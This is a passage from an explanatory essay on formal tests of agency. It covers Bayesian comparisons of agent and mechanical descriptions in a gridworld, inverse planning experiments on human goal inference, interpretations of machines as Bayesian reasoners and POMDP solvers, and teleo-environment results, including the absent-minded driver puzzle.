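An agent description easily outperforms a mechanical one in which the device ignores walls. If the device's rule can depend on what is in front of it and on its last action, it only has to learn to carry on when the way is clear and to turn right at a wall. The likelihoods are then 1/56 for the five steps up with a clear way ahead, 1/4 for the turn, and 1/35 for the four steps to the right with a clear way ahead. Their product is 1/7,840, so this better mechanical description lowers the odds in favour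 of an agent to about 178 to 1, although the system's behaviour is the same.

Under the agent mixture, one wrong step among the ten makes the path 30 times less likely, because the formula accounts for ten places where the mistake could have happened and three wrong actions the system could have taken at each.

### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tried their method in a small simulated maze with colored balloons. They moved a triangle through the maze themselves and calculated whether its path was more like that of an agent or a device.

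Described as a device, the triangle can respond to the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and to its last action. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts, and the device mixture learns separate probabilities for the four actions in each. Described as an agent, the triangle knows the whole maze and wants to reach one of the balloons.

The table gives −ln of each description's likelihood, in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If two descriptions differ by x nats, the odds are eˣ to 1 in favor of the one with the lower value.

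| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Changes its goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
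| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

These odds come from the likelihoods. For two of the paths, the posterior probabilities that Orseau and colleagues printed don't match them. For the wall-follower, they printed a −ln posterior of 17.24 for the agent description, but it should equal the difference between the two descriptions' −ln likelihoods, which is 25.46. For the circling path, they printed 19.40, but the difference is 19.47. The result is "device" for both paths with either set of figures.

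The circling path has a very short mechanical description. If the triangle meets four contexts six times each, and always does the same thing in each, the device description takes about 17.7 nats, close to the 18.01 that Orseau and colleagues reported. A goal of reaching any one of the four balloons would not explain why the triangle keeps circling. For the wall-follower, a rule for turning when it faces a wall describes the path without any goal, such as avoiding walls.

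The poor route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The triangle still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a device that reacted only to the next cell would be unlikely to get there. This matters because the intentional stance would be of little use if it worked only on systems that never made mistakes.

A high posterior probability for one description may only mean that the other predicts the path slightly worse. The random path is an example. Treating each step as a roll of a fair four-sided die gives a total log loss of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6 nats, which is lower than the loss of either mixture. But the method compares only the two mixtures, so it still gives "device" a probability of 0.92.

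In the path with a change of goal, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent must have the same goal throughout, much of this path is a mistake whichever balloon is its goal. The agent mixture then has a log loss of 92.14 nats, which would favour a device by about a trillion to 1, so Orseau and colleagues had to change the mixture for this path.

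They fixed this with a *switching prior*. After step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1), and otherwise draws a goal afresh. The probability of no fresh draw after any of the first 50 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 50/51 = 1/51, so if the agent never changes its goal, allowing for a change lowers the log probability of its path by at most about 3.9 nats. For the path in the table, it raised the log probability by about 62 nats. The method can also track each goal's probability over time. The probability remained spread among several balloons while the triangle's steps suited them all, and it settled on green only after the triangle had entered the maze's middle corridor.

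### How people work out a goal

The idea that an agent might change its goal partway came from psychology. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) studied how people infer goals from movements. They modelled this as *inverse planning*, which is inverse reinforcement learning in which the observer is human. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given the goal times the prior probability of the goal.

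Their model of planning also tolerates mistakes, but in a different way from ε. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. An action's value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal by taking it. At β = 2, an action that saves one unit of cost is about 7.4 times as likely as the alternative. Mistakes are therefore rarer the more cost they add. This seems more realistic than the model of Orseau and colleagues, in which all wrong actions at a given step are equally likely.

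In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot moving around a maze towards one of three lettered goals. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien, then paused the animation at various points and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to goal B. If the dot went round the wall instead, people thought it was probably not going to B. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds.

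Baker and colleagues compared people's answers with four models. In the first, the dot had a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal could change after any action with a constant probability, whereas in Orseau and colleagues' model the probability of switching declines over time. In the third, the dot could have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. The fourth was a simple heuristic that used only the dot's latest move and treated whatever it had just moved towards as its goal.

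In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the dot's path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
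|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goals model in the first experiment, so the correlations alone are not strong evidence for inverse planning. Baker and colleagues got better evidence from trials designed to separate the two. The dot's latest moves in these trials fitted goals A and B equally well, but it had earlier gone round the wall, although the gap would have been a quicker way to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic's ratings for the two were about equal because it didn't take the detour into account.

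Subgoals matter in the third experiment because an observer who assumes enough of them can explain any path. For example, someone who wanders on the way home might have wanted to visit every street corner they passed. Baker and colleagues' model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, so one small detour is only weak evidence of a subgoal. Repeated detours through the same place, from different starting points, are much stronger evidence. People's predictions closely followed this pattern.

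People may start making such inferences in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants of six to twelve months expected a shape on a screen to take the most efficient route to its goal, even after the obstacles changed. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that later inverse planning models can also closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, habits and intelligence.

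These are good results for a very simple setting, and they concern which goal people attribute to the dot, because Baker and colleagues had told them in advance that it was an agent. Baker and colleagues also sketched a two-level model that might decide whether something is an agent. The upper level would choose between intentional, animate and inanimate explanations of a movement, and the lower level would choose a particular explanation within each class, such as a goal. Orseau and colleagues' comparison has much the same structure, but they designed it for an artificial observer and did not test it against human judgements.

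### A goal of going in circles

Orseau and colleagues chose their four goals by hand, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose we add a fifth goal, patrolling the exact circuit that the circling triangle follows, and give all five equal weight. Each of the 25 steps is the only best action for that goal, so the agent mixture gives the path a likelihood of at least 1/5 × 1/26, or 1/130. Its negative log-likelihood falls from 37.48 nats to about 4.9. The odds change from 290 million to 1 in favor of a device to about 500,000 to 1 in favor of an agent.

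A fifth of the weight is too much for a goal we made up after seeing the path. If each goal's weight is 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, the device remains the better description as long as the patrol goal takes more than about 21 bits to state. Whether it takes that many depends on the language. It might not in a language with a short word for "patrol", although such a language might well have a short way to state the device's rule too.

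The same problem arises for every deterministic system, since there is always some goal that makes its behaviour optimal. A vague goal is less of a problem. Indifference to everything is consistent with any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good. The agent mixture therefore gives each of the four actions the same probability, which is no better than guessing at random, and ten steps have a likelihood of less than one in a million.

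*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion to the paper by McGregor and colleagues, questions whether anyone can in principle tell agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. The same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sort systems into two classes. Orseau and colleagues partly answer this by accepting that every system has both an agent description and a mechanical one, and asking only which is better for a given observer. But then they need a good reason to prefer some weights to others.

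The agents in the experiments also have very few beliefs to get wrong. They know the maze, although the general theory allows agents to be uncertain about their environment and to learn. A mouse might go to the corner where the cheese was yesterday, unaware that someone has moved it. The experimental version of the method would count each step towards that corner as a random error. Using Dennett's recipe, we would attribute to the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is, and predict every step. An error rate is therefore a poor description of a system that has a goal but is wrong about how to reach it.

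### Rewriting an agent as a device

Orseau and colleagues also considered a version of their method that would not depend on hand-picked lists. The device mixture would include every computable rule, and a rule whose shortest program had ℓ bits would have a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This is a variant of the *universal prior*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its great advantage is that it learns fast. If some program with ℓ bits describes a system correctly, the mixture's total cost for recording the behaviour is never more than ℓ bits above that program's own cost, however long the observer watches. The agent mixture could likewise include every computable utility function. (The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has also proposed a definition of agency in which simplicity matters.)

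A universal device mixture includes programs that plan. If a general planning program takes c bits, then for any goal that takes ℓ bits to state, there is a device program of about c + ℓ bits that consists of the planner followed by the goal. This program makes exactly the same predictions as the agent, and its weight is only 2^c times smaller, so the odds in favour of an agent can never be higher than about 2^c to 1. If c were 20, the limit would be about a million to 1, and no amount of further purposeful behaviour would raise it.

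A real planner would be longer than 20 bits, so the limit might be generous in practice. The agent description has an advantage because both descriptions can use the same planner, but only the device description has to include the planner's bits in its length.

Orseau and colleagues fixed this by giving devices a *speed prior*, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. In one common form, a program's weight halves, a penalty of one bit, each time its running time doubles. A device that plans each move and takes a million times as long as one that follows a simple rule would then be penalised by about 20 more bits. The penalty for rewriting an agent as a device therefore grows with the amount of planning the behaviour requires.

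This repair makes the opposite problem worse, because the agent description is still not penalized for the length or running time of its planning. Anyone can therefore avoid the time penalty on a slow device by redescribing it as an agent whose goal is to do whatever the device would do. Orseau and colleagues saw that everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested squaring the weight of each goal, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), so that a 100-bit goal counts as if it had 200 bits.

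Squaring the weights penalises an invented goal that contains a whole device, because such a goal is long, but it also penalises any other long goal. A delivery driver's real goal may be to visit fifty particular addresses before noon, and listing those addresses takes many bits. Orseau and colleagues offered the squared weight only as an example and gave no argument for a penalty of that size. The gridworld experiments don't test the squared weight either, since they used neither the universal prior nor the speed prior.

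They also mentioned a prior that would depend on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. This seems more promising to me than adjusting an exponent, because it would penalize a description that involves planning according to how hard that planning is for the observer. Describing a chess computer as "it wants to win" would then carry a lot of weight for a strong chess player and almost none for someone who has never learned the game. The drawback is that there would be no single answer to how agent-like the computer is, and Dennett wanted to avoid that kind of dependence on the observer.

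### One choice, and a rock in a pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Orseau and colleagues' definition fails when a system has very few options. If the system only ever makes one choice between two actions, its behaviour already has a very short description, and mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

We can see this in Orseau and colleagues' formulas. Suppose a mouse can go left or right in a box that always looks the same, with cheese always on the right. It goes right ten times out of ten. The agent mixture gives this a likelihood of 1/11, as before. With only two actions, the device mixture gives 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is also 1/11. The two formulas give the same likelihood for every sequence of lefts and rights, so the odds stay at exactly 1 to 1 however long we watch.

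One reply is to watch the mouse in more situations. Suppose it faces the same choice once in each of ten boxes that look quite different, and goes to the side with the cheese every time. A device mixture that treats each box as a new context carries nothing over from one box to the next, so it gives the ten choices a likelihood of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese still gives them 1/11. The odds are now about 93 to 1 for an agent. This resembles Bennett's unity condition, because the goal connects ten episodes that the mechanical description has to treat separately.

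The reply doesn't help with a system that only ever faces one situation. We could still have evidence beyond the system's actual behaviour, so even odds aren't necessarily the right answer. For example, we might know that the mouse would go left if someone moved the cheese, even though nobody ever does. A method that looks only at actual behaviour can't use that knowledge.

In Kenton and colleagues' other example of this weakness, a rock is, by chance, exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is therefore optimal for reducing the flow of water, and they thought Orseau and colleagues' method might wrongly classify it as an agent.

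The gridworld formulas favor describing a motionless rock as an agent if "stay put" is one of four possible actions and "block the pipe" is one of four possible goals. After ten steps of staying put, the odds that the rock is an agent are 6.5 to 1, the same as for something that moves ten steps straight up a corridor. The odds keep rising while the rock stays put. After T steps they are at least (T + 2)(T + 3)/24 to 1, which is about 438 to 1 after a hundred steps.

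But this advantage comes mostly from how the device mixture is set up. It starts by treating all combinations of action probabilities as equally likely, and very few of them make one action nearly certain, so it adjusts slowly to a rock that only ever does one thing. If each device instead has one usual action and an unknown error rate, just as each agent has one goal and an unknown error rate, the device mixture also assigns the ten steps a probability of at least 1/44, and the advantage disappears. Giving shorter descriptions more weight then favours the device, because "stay put" is shorter than any description that mentions pipes and water, so the rock doesn't qualify as an agent, for the same reason as Dennett's lectern.

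A harder case is an object that responds to its surroundings in many different ways, all of them optimal by accident. A simple goal might describe it, but "stay put" wouldn't. Such accidents are very unlikely. If an object's response in each of twenty contexts is fixed at random from four options, the chance that all twenty suit a goal we chose in advance is 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. When we find a match that good, it is usually reasonable to suspect that somebody designed the object, or that training or natural selection shaped it. A lucky match is more likely if we look through many goals after seeing the behaviour, which is another reason to give complicated goals little weight.

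The method gives good evidence that something has fitted the behaviour to the goal, but it can't show that the system itself would adjust it any further. An accidental object and a purposeful one that behave alike in every situation we observe will get the same odds, and more observations of the same kind won't separate them. Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would not, because if someone installed a wider pipe, it would stay the same size and the water would run past it.

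## Attributing beliefs and goals that stay consistent over time

Suppose a mouse steps left and then back to the right, having seen and smelled nothing new in between. We could explain this by saying that it believed the cheese was on the left when it took the first step and on the right when it took the second. Although each belief fully explains its step, the two together are a poor account of the mouse's mind, because the mouse had no reason to change its belief.

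In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) proposed a test for when an observer can treat a system's internal states as beliefs. Each new input must change those beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Orseau and colleagues had compared an agent description with a mechanical one to see which predicted better, whereas here the observer already knows the mechanics and wants to know which beliefs are consistent with them.

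### Reading internal states as beliefs

Virgo and colleagues define a *machine* as a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and input. To interpret the machine, an observer first imagines a world with a hidden state and specifies how probable each next hidden state and each input would be. The observer then assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states.

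The interpretation is consistent if it passes the following check. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. Let P_y be the probabilities that follow from the belief assigned to y and the imagined world. For every hidden state h, the belief assigned to y′ must then satisfy

belief in h at y′ = P_y(next hidden state is h, and next input is s) / P_y(next input is s).

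This is Bayes' rule, and it has to hold for every move that the machine can make.

One example is a machine that stores a single number d, adding 1 when its input is "heads" and subtracting 1 when its input is "tails". An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs, where the first coin lands heads 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3. The observer treats d as the belief that the odds are 2^d to 1 in favour of the first coin. At d = 1, the belief in the first coin is 2/3. The probability that the coin is the first one and lands heads is then 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the total probability of heads is 4/9 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. After a head, the belief should be (4/9) / (5/9) = 4/5. The machine's new state matches this, since d = 2 stands for odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5.

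But the counter doesn't require those two coins. If the coins instead land heads 3/4 and 1/4 of the time, the observer can treat d as odds of 3^d to 1, and the check works just as well. The same state, d = 1, then stands for 75 per cent confidence instead of 67. Virgo and colleagues accepted that we could never determine from the machine's workings which interpretation was correct. They left open whether we could determine it from something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or what natural selection favoured.

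The inputs may also not come from a coin. If they alternate between heads and tails, d goes back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, and we can still consistently interpret the machine as treating each input as an independent toss, though its beliefs are then wrong. Virgo and colleagues wanted to allow for this because a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another. Work on the free energy principle usually derives a system's model from its actual surroundings, which leaves less room for false beliefs. A consistent interpretation can also attribute a false belief to the mouse that goes to the corner where the cheese was yesterday.

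### A thermostat with a loose switch

Thermostats do surprisingly well on this test. A simple thermostat has two internal states, and it enters "heat" after every cold reading and "off" after every warm one. If an observer assumes that the sensor is always right, "heat" stands for certainty that the room is cold, and every update is correct under that assumption.

The observer could instead imagine that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each moment, whatever it was before, and that the sensor is right nine times out of ten. The probability of a cold room and a cold reading together is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of a cold reading is 0.5. After a cold reading, the belief that the room is cold should therefore be 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, whatever the thermostat's previous state. If "heat" stands for 90 per cent confidence that the room is cold, this interpretation is consistent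 too. The test allows it even though it attributes to the thermostat a very odd view of how rooms behave.

Now suppose the switch is slightly loose, and once in a million readings the thermostat ends up in the wrong state. A cold reading may then leave it in either "heat" or "off". Bayes' rule allows only one new belief for a given old belief and reading, so a consistent interpretation must assign "heat" and "off" the same belief, which no reading can change. Virgo and colleagues proved more generally that if a machine with finitely many states can go from any state to any other under any input, every consistent interpretation assigns the same belief to all of its states.

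The test depends only on which moves are possible, not on how probable they are, so it makes no difference how rare the fault is. Even a one-in-a-million fault would remove every belief a thermostat could have, which seems absurd. This is a serious problem for using the test on physical devices, since nearly all of them go wrong occasionally. Virgo and colleagues expected that someone could write a similar condition for approximate reasoning, but they did not have one.

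The test is too lenient in another way. If an attributed belief gives an input zero probability but the input arrives, Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe next. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible* and let the machine move to any state after one. They compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An observer can therefore keep a bad interpretation by adding the belief that the inputs it fails on never happen. Virgo and colleagues suggest either allowing some states to have no interpretation, so that the belief after such an input can be undefined, or making the test stricter, so that the belief must be meaningful even then.

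In control engineering, the *internal model principle* holds, roughly, that a controller can fully cancel a disturbance only if it contains a model of whatever produces it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects that kind of model to the interpretations of Virgo and colleagues, although the two ideas of a model have quite different origins.

### Adding a goal

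A machine that only updates beliefs doesn't use them to act. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals and actions. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which someone acts on a world whose state is hidden, with sensor readings that give only partial information about it. Each action affects the hidden state and earns a reward that depends on that state. The aim is to maximize total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The standard way to solve a POMDP is to keep a belief about the hidden state, update it by Bayes' rule, and look up the best action for that belief.

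For Biehl and Virgo, a machine has a consistent interpretation as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions:

1. Its internal states stand for beliefs about the hidden state, and these beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires, given the input and the machine's own last action.
2. In every internal state, its output is the best action for the belief that the state stands for.

One proposal is to use the word "agent" for the machine together with the decision problem. On this definition, no machine is an agent by itself, since the same machine may be paired with several problems.

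They showed that such machines exist by constructing one from a problem that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978. The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188, and 2 otherwise. Fixed formulas update m after each input. If m starts at 0, for example, an input of 1 changes it to 0.25, and a second input of 1 changes it to about 0.62. We could run this machine for a long time without suspecting that it had a goal.

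Biehl and Virgo interpret m as the probability that the hidden state is state 1, so m = 0 means certainty that it is state 2. At m = 0, the machine outputs action 1, which in Sondik's problem sends the world from state 2 to either state with probability 1/2. An input of 1 then has a probability of 1/5 if the new state is state 1, and 3/5 if it is state 2. After this input, the new belief in state 1 should therefore be (1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4, which matches the formula.

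The threshold also makes sense. Action 1 has a value of 4 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, while action 2 has values of 0 and −3. Biehl and Virgo call these values rewards, but the machine's outputs are right only if the values are costs, as they were in Sondik's problem. If only the next step mattered, the two actions would cost the same at m = 0.2, where 8m − 4 = 3m − 3. The machine switches at 0.1188 because its actions also affect what happens later and the information it receives.

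These costs and rewards, like the hidden state, exist only in the interpretation, so the best action in the imagined problem can be disastrous in the real world. The first condition alone is even more permissive. A machine with no outputs can satisfy it while the observer imagines that the machine is influencing the hidden state.

The second condition is strict because it requires the best action every time. A mouse that wants the cheese but slips once in ten trials fails it, unless the observer finds another problem for which the slips are also optimal. Biehl and Virgo said they made such assumptions to be precise, not because they thought them realistic for living things.

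### Leaving out the inside

Both of these tests require knowledge of a system's internal states. McGregor and colleagues instead considered only what a system does in response to its inputs.

They describe a system as a *transducer*, which gives a probability for each possible output. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, which gives the probabilities for the next output, and so on without end. For example, a mouse might start as a transducer that goes left or right with equal probability. If it goes left and smells a cat, it becomes one that goes right with probability 0.9. Such a transducer is a policy, described so that what remains of it after each step is also a policy.

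This definition of a transducer refers to other transducers, and there is no simplest transducer to start from. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* makes the definition rigorous using *coinduction*, a method for defining and reasoning about things that unfold forever. Ordinary induction plays the same role for things built up from a first case.

McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the system's complete policy, which specifies what the system would do after every possible series of inputs, including those that never occur. This is far more than Orseau and colleagues' observer knew.

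The observer then looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that takes in the system's actions and produces sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", that the system never receives. The system's attributed goal is to maximize the probability of *at least one* success, so ten successes are no better than one.

A teleo-environment covers both what a system believes and what it wants, and McGregor and colleagues saw no easy way to separate the two. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually takes the environment as known and infers only the goal. Attributing a teleo-environment to a system is *permissible* if no other policy would have a higher probability of success in it than the system's own. Suppose a mouse has one choice and goes right. Wherever the cheese really is, it is permissible to say that the mouse wants cheese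 and is 90 per cent sure the cheese is on the right. It is equally permissible to say that the mouse is 60 per cent sure, because going right is still the best choice.

### Acting as if success had not yet come

Suppose that an attribution is permissible, and the system then takes an action and receives an input. McGregor and colleagues found that simply updating the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule on the action and the input can give the wrong beliefs for the system afterwards.

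In one example, a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to environment X, where action A would bring success again. With probability 0.1, the step fails and leads to environment Y, where only action B would bring success. The system's sensors can't distinguish X from Y.

Suppose someone on shore wants to warn a passing ship about some rocks. They have just fired a flare and have time for one more signal. With probability 0.9, the crew saw the flare and switched on their radio, so a radio message (A) would give them a second warning. Otherwise the radio is still off, and only a signal lamp (B) will reach them.

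| Second signal | Chance of success from now on | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| A (radio) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B (lamp) | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 |

The person should use the lamp, because if the crew saw the flare, what anyone does now doesn't matter. But someone who updated in the ordinary way, and then tried to maximise the chance of success from now on, would be 90 per cent sure of X and choose the radio.

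McGregor and colleagues call the update that works *value-laden filtering*. "Filtering" is the usual name for tracking a changing hidden state by Bayes' rule. Value-laden filtering conditions on the system's action, its sensor reading, and the assumption that the system has not just succeeded. In the example, ruling out success rules out X, so the system acts as if it were certain of being in Y and chooses B. It does this although it never received a signal of failure and has probably succeeded already.

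*Formalising the intentional stance 2* contains a proof that this update always works for a system with unlimited abilities. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy after any possible series of actions and readings is optimal for the teleo-environment updated by value-laden filtering. The proof relies on the equation

chance of at least one success = chance of success now + chance of no success now × chance of success later, given none now.

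Suppose the rest of the policy were not the best one for the case where success has not yet come. We could then build a new policy that matches the old one, except that it switches to the better continuation after that particular series of actions and readings. This would leave the first term unchanged and increase the second, so the new policy would do better overall and the old one could not have been optimal.

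A second example in the same paper shows that the failure of ordinary updating doesn't depend on a final choice. The system can play 0 or 1, and succeeds with probability 3/4 at each step as long as it follows the rules. The rule is to play 0 until the first success and 1 after that, and breaking the current rule prevents any later success. Always playing 0 is optimal, because only the first success counts. After one step, ordinary updating assigns a 1/4 chance that the first rule still applies and a 3/4 chance that the second does. Under those beliefs, always playing 0 has a success probability of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16, and always playing 1 has 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16. (The wrong action still gets 3/4 because the environment produces its signal at the same moment as the system acts, before the penalty takes effect.) An optimal system that keeps playing 0 would therefore seem irrational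 after one step, even though it had made no mistake.

An observer can instead keep ordinary Bayesian updating and change the attributed goal. McGregor and colleagues define a *truncated* version of any teleo-environment, which is the same except that it never signals success a second time. Every policy has the same chance of at least one success in both versions. In the truncated version of the ship example, the person remains 90 per cent sure that the crew saw the flare, but gains nothing from reaching them again. The radio is then worth 0 and the lamp 0.1, so the person chooses the lamp.

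The same choice therefore has two permissible accounts. In the first, the person has become certain that the crew missed the flare. In the second, the person thinks the crew almost certainly saw it, but cares only about the case in which they didn't. We would surely describe a human being in the second way, but we would be relying on other knowledge about people, such as what this one would say if asked. If the policy covers only the choice of signal, we can't use it to decide between the two accounts.

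### Behaviour that a goal can specify

Because so many attributions are permissible, a stricter requirement might be more useful. A teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one, so anyone who knew the beliefs and the goal could work out exactly what the system would do. We might expect only agents to have behaviour that some goal specifies.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that a goal can specify a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history.

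One half of the proof shows that no teleo-environment can specify a policy that involves chance. Suppose a mouse goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Its chance of success is 0.7 times that of a mouse that always goes left, plus 0.3 times that of a mouse that always goes right. This weighted average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of the simpler mice does as well or better, and the random mouse can at best tie for first place. The same argument works for a policy that involves chance at only one point in a long history, because we can split it into two policies that differ only at that point.

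For the other half, we take any deterministic policy and construct a teleo-environment that specifies it. At every step, this environment gives a random sensor reading and signals success with probability 3/4, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy would do. After a single departure, it never signals success again. The probability that a system following the policy never succeeds is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × … = 0, so such a system is certain to succeed eventually.

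Any other policy must depart from this one after some history, and that history has some chance of occurring before the first success. Suppose there are two possible readings, and a rival policy differs only in its third action, and only after one particular pair of readings. That pair has probability 1/4, and the chance of no success in the first three steps is 1/64, so the rival fails with probability 1/256, which makes it slightly worse than the original. The readings have to be random so that the environment tests the system in every situation. Success has to remain uncertain because once the system had definitely succeeded, its later actions would not matter.

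Dennett's lectern qualifies under this theorem. It always stays put, so there is a teleo-environment in which staying put is uniquely optimal, namely one in which any movement would make success impossible. This is very close to the belief and desire that Dennett invented for it. A thermostat without faults also qualifies. Block's lookup table doesn't, because it chooses at random among its stored conversations. A language model that draws its words at random also fails, but the same model qualifies if it always picks the most likely word. That difference is not what people have in mind when they argue about whether language models are agents.

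McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that we can identify agents by whether they behave optimally for some task. It applies even to an observer who knows what the system would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour won't help. Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, because every policy is optimal for one that never signals success. If we require the system to be uniquely optimal, we learn only whether it is deterministic.

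The theorem does not rule out every method of detecting agents from behaviour. The teleo-environment in the proof contains a complete copy of the policy, so describing it takes at least about as many bits as describing the policy directly. A method that gives less weight to long descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues' does, will give very little weight to attributions that use this teleo-environment unless the behaviour is very simple. But such a method then relies on the weights, rather than on optimality, to separate agents from other things.

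Decision theorists have long had similar-looking results. In the best-known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Their theorem starts from the person's preferences and fixes the utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. But McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, and the teleo-environments that specify the same behaviour may have almost nothing in common.

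### The absent-minded driver

Real systems have limited memory and limited time to think. One way to allow for this is to count the resources a decision uses against it. McGregor and colleagues instead compare a system only with others that have the same limits. They illustrate the effects with the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997.

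In McGregor and colleagues' version, a driver is on a motorway with endless identical exits and wants to turn off at the second one. The driver has no memory, so can't tell whether any exits have gone by. The driver can therefore only choose a fixed probability p of turning off, which applies at every exit. The probability of passing the first exit and turning off at the second is (1 − p) × p.

A driver who always turns takes the first exit, and one who never turns drives on forever, so neither achieves the goal of taking the second exit. The best memoryless policy is to turn with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds with probability 1/4. So among memoryless policies, a goal can specify random behaviour. A driver with a memory would count the exits and always succeed.

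However, the attributed beliefs no longer update properly. At the start, we can attribute to the driver the goal of taking the second exit and correct beliefs about the motorway. If the driver passes the first exit, updating those beliefs gives the belief that the next exit is the right one. Under that belief, the driver's policy has only a 1/2 chance of success, while another memoryless driver who turned off with probability 0.9 would have a 0.9 chance. The policy that was best before the first exit is therefore no longer best for the updated beliefs, although neither the driver nor the policy has changed.

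The earlier proof breaks down because it constructs a policy that behaves one way up to a certain point and another way afterwards. A driver without memory can't switch like this, since it applies the same rule at every exit. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* shows that value-laden filtering still works for any class of policies that allows this kind of splicing, such as the class of all deterministic policies. Limits on memory generally rule splicing out. The paper also argues informally that the problem can arise without randomisation. In another example, a system with several memory states has a deterministic best policy, but it must use one of those states to get started and then lacks that state for the rest of the task.

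It seems right not to attribute the updated belief to the driver, who has forgotten passing the exit. But this makes consistency over time a questionable requirement for beliefs in general, because people constantly forget things and we still attribute beliefs to them. Value-laden filtering covers only those who can use their whole history. A better theory would describe how beliefs ought to change in someone with a given memory.

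### Better and worse attributions

Dennett thought that the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others, and he excluded the lectern for that reason. McGregor and colleagues describe this idea as a "crucial missing component" of their work. Their framework determines which attributions are permissible, but not which are more natural or useful. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope, but their mathematics doesn't distinguish this attribution from "it wants the cheese".

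They suspected that bounded rationality might be the answer. This is plausible, because a system's limits rule out some attributions. If a mouse could remember only its last few turns, it would be odd to credit it with a plan that depended on the whole route. But the absent-minded driver problem suggests that if we account for such limits, we will lose the neat rule for updating beliefs, which was the framework's main advantage over a bare list of things a system might want.

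Attributions in this framework also have no particular form. Someone may believe there are seven biscuits in a jar without ever having thought that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A teleo-environment can't express this difference, since both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. McGregor and colleagues thought the form of a belief would matter for explaining delays and mistakes. A person who knows there are seven biscuits will answer at once if asked how many there are, but may need a moment to work out the square, and may get it wrong.

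## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a system wants and believes

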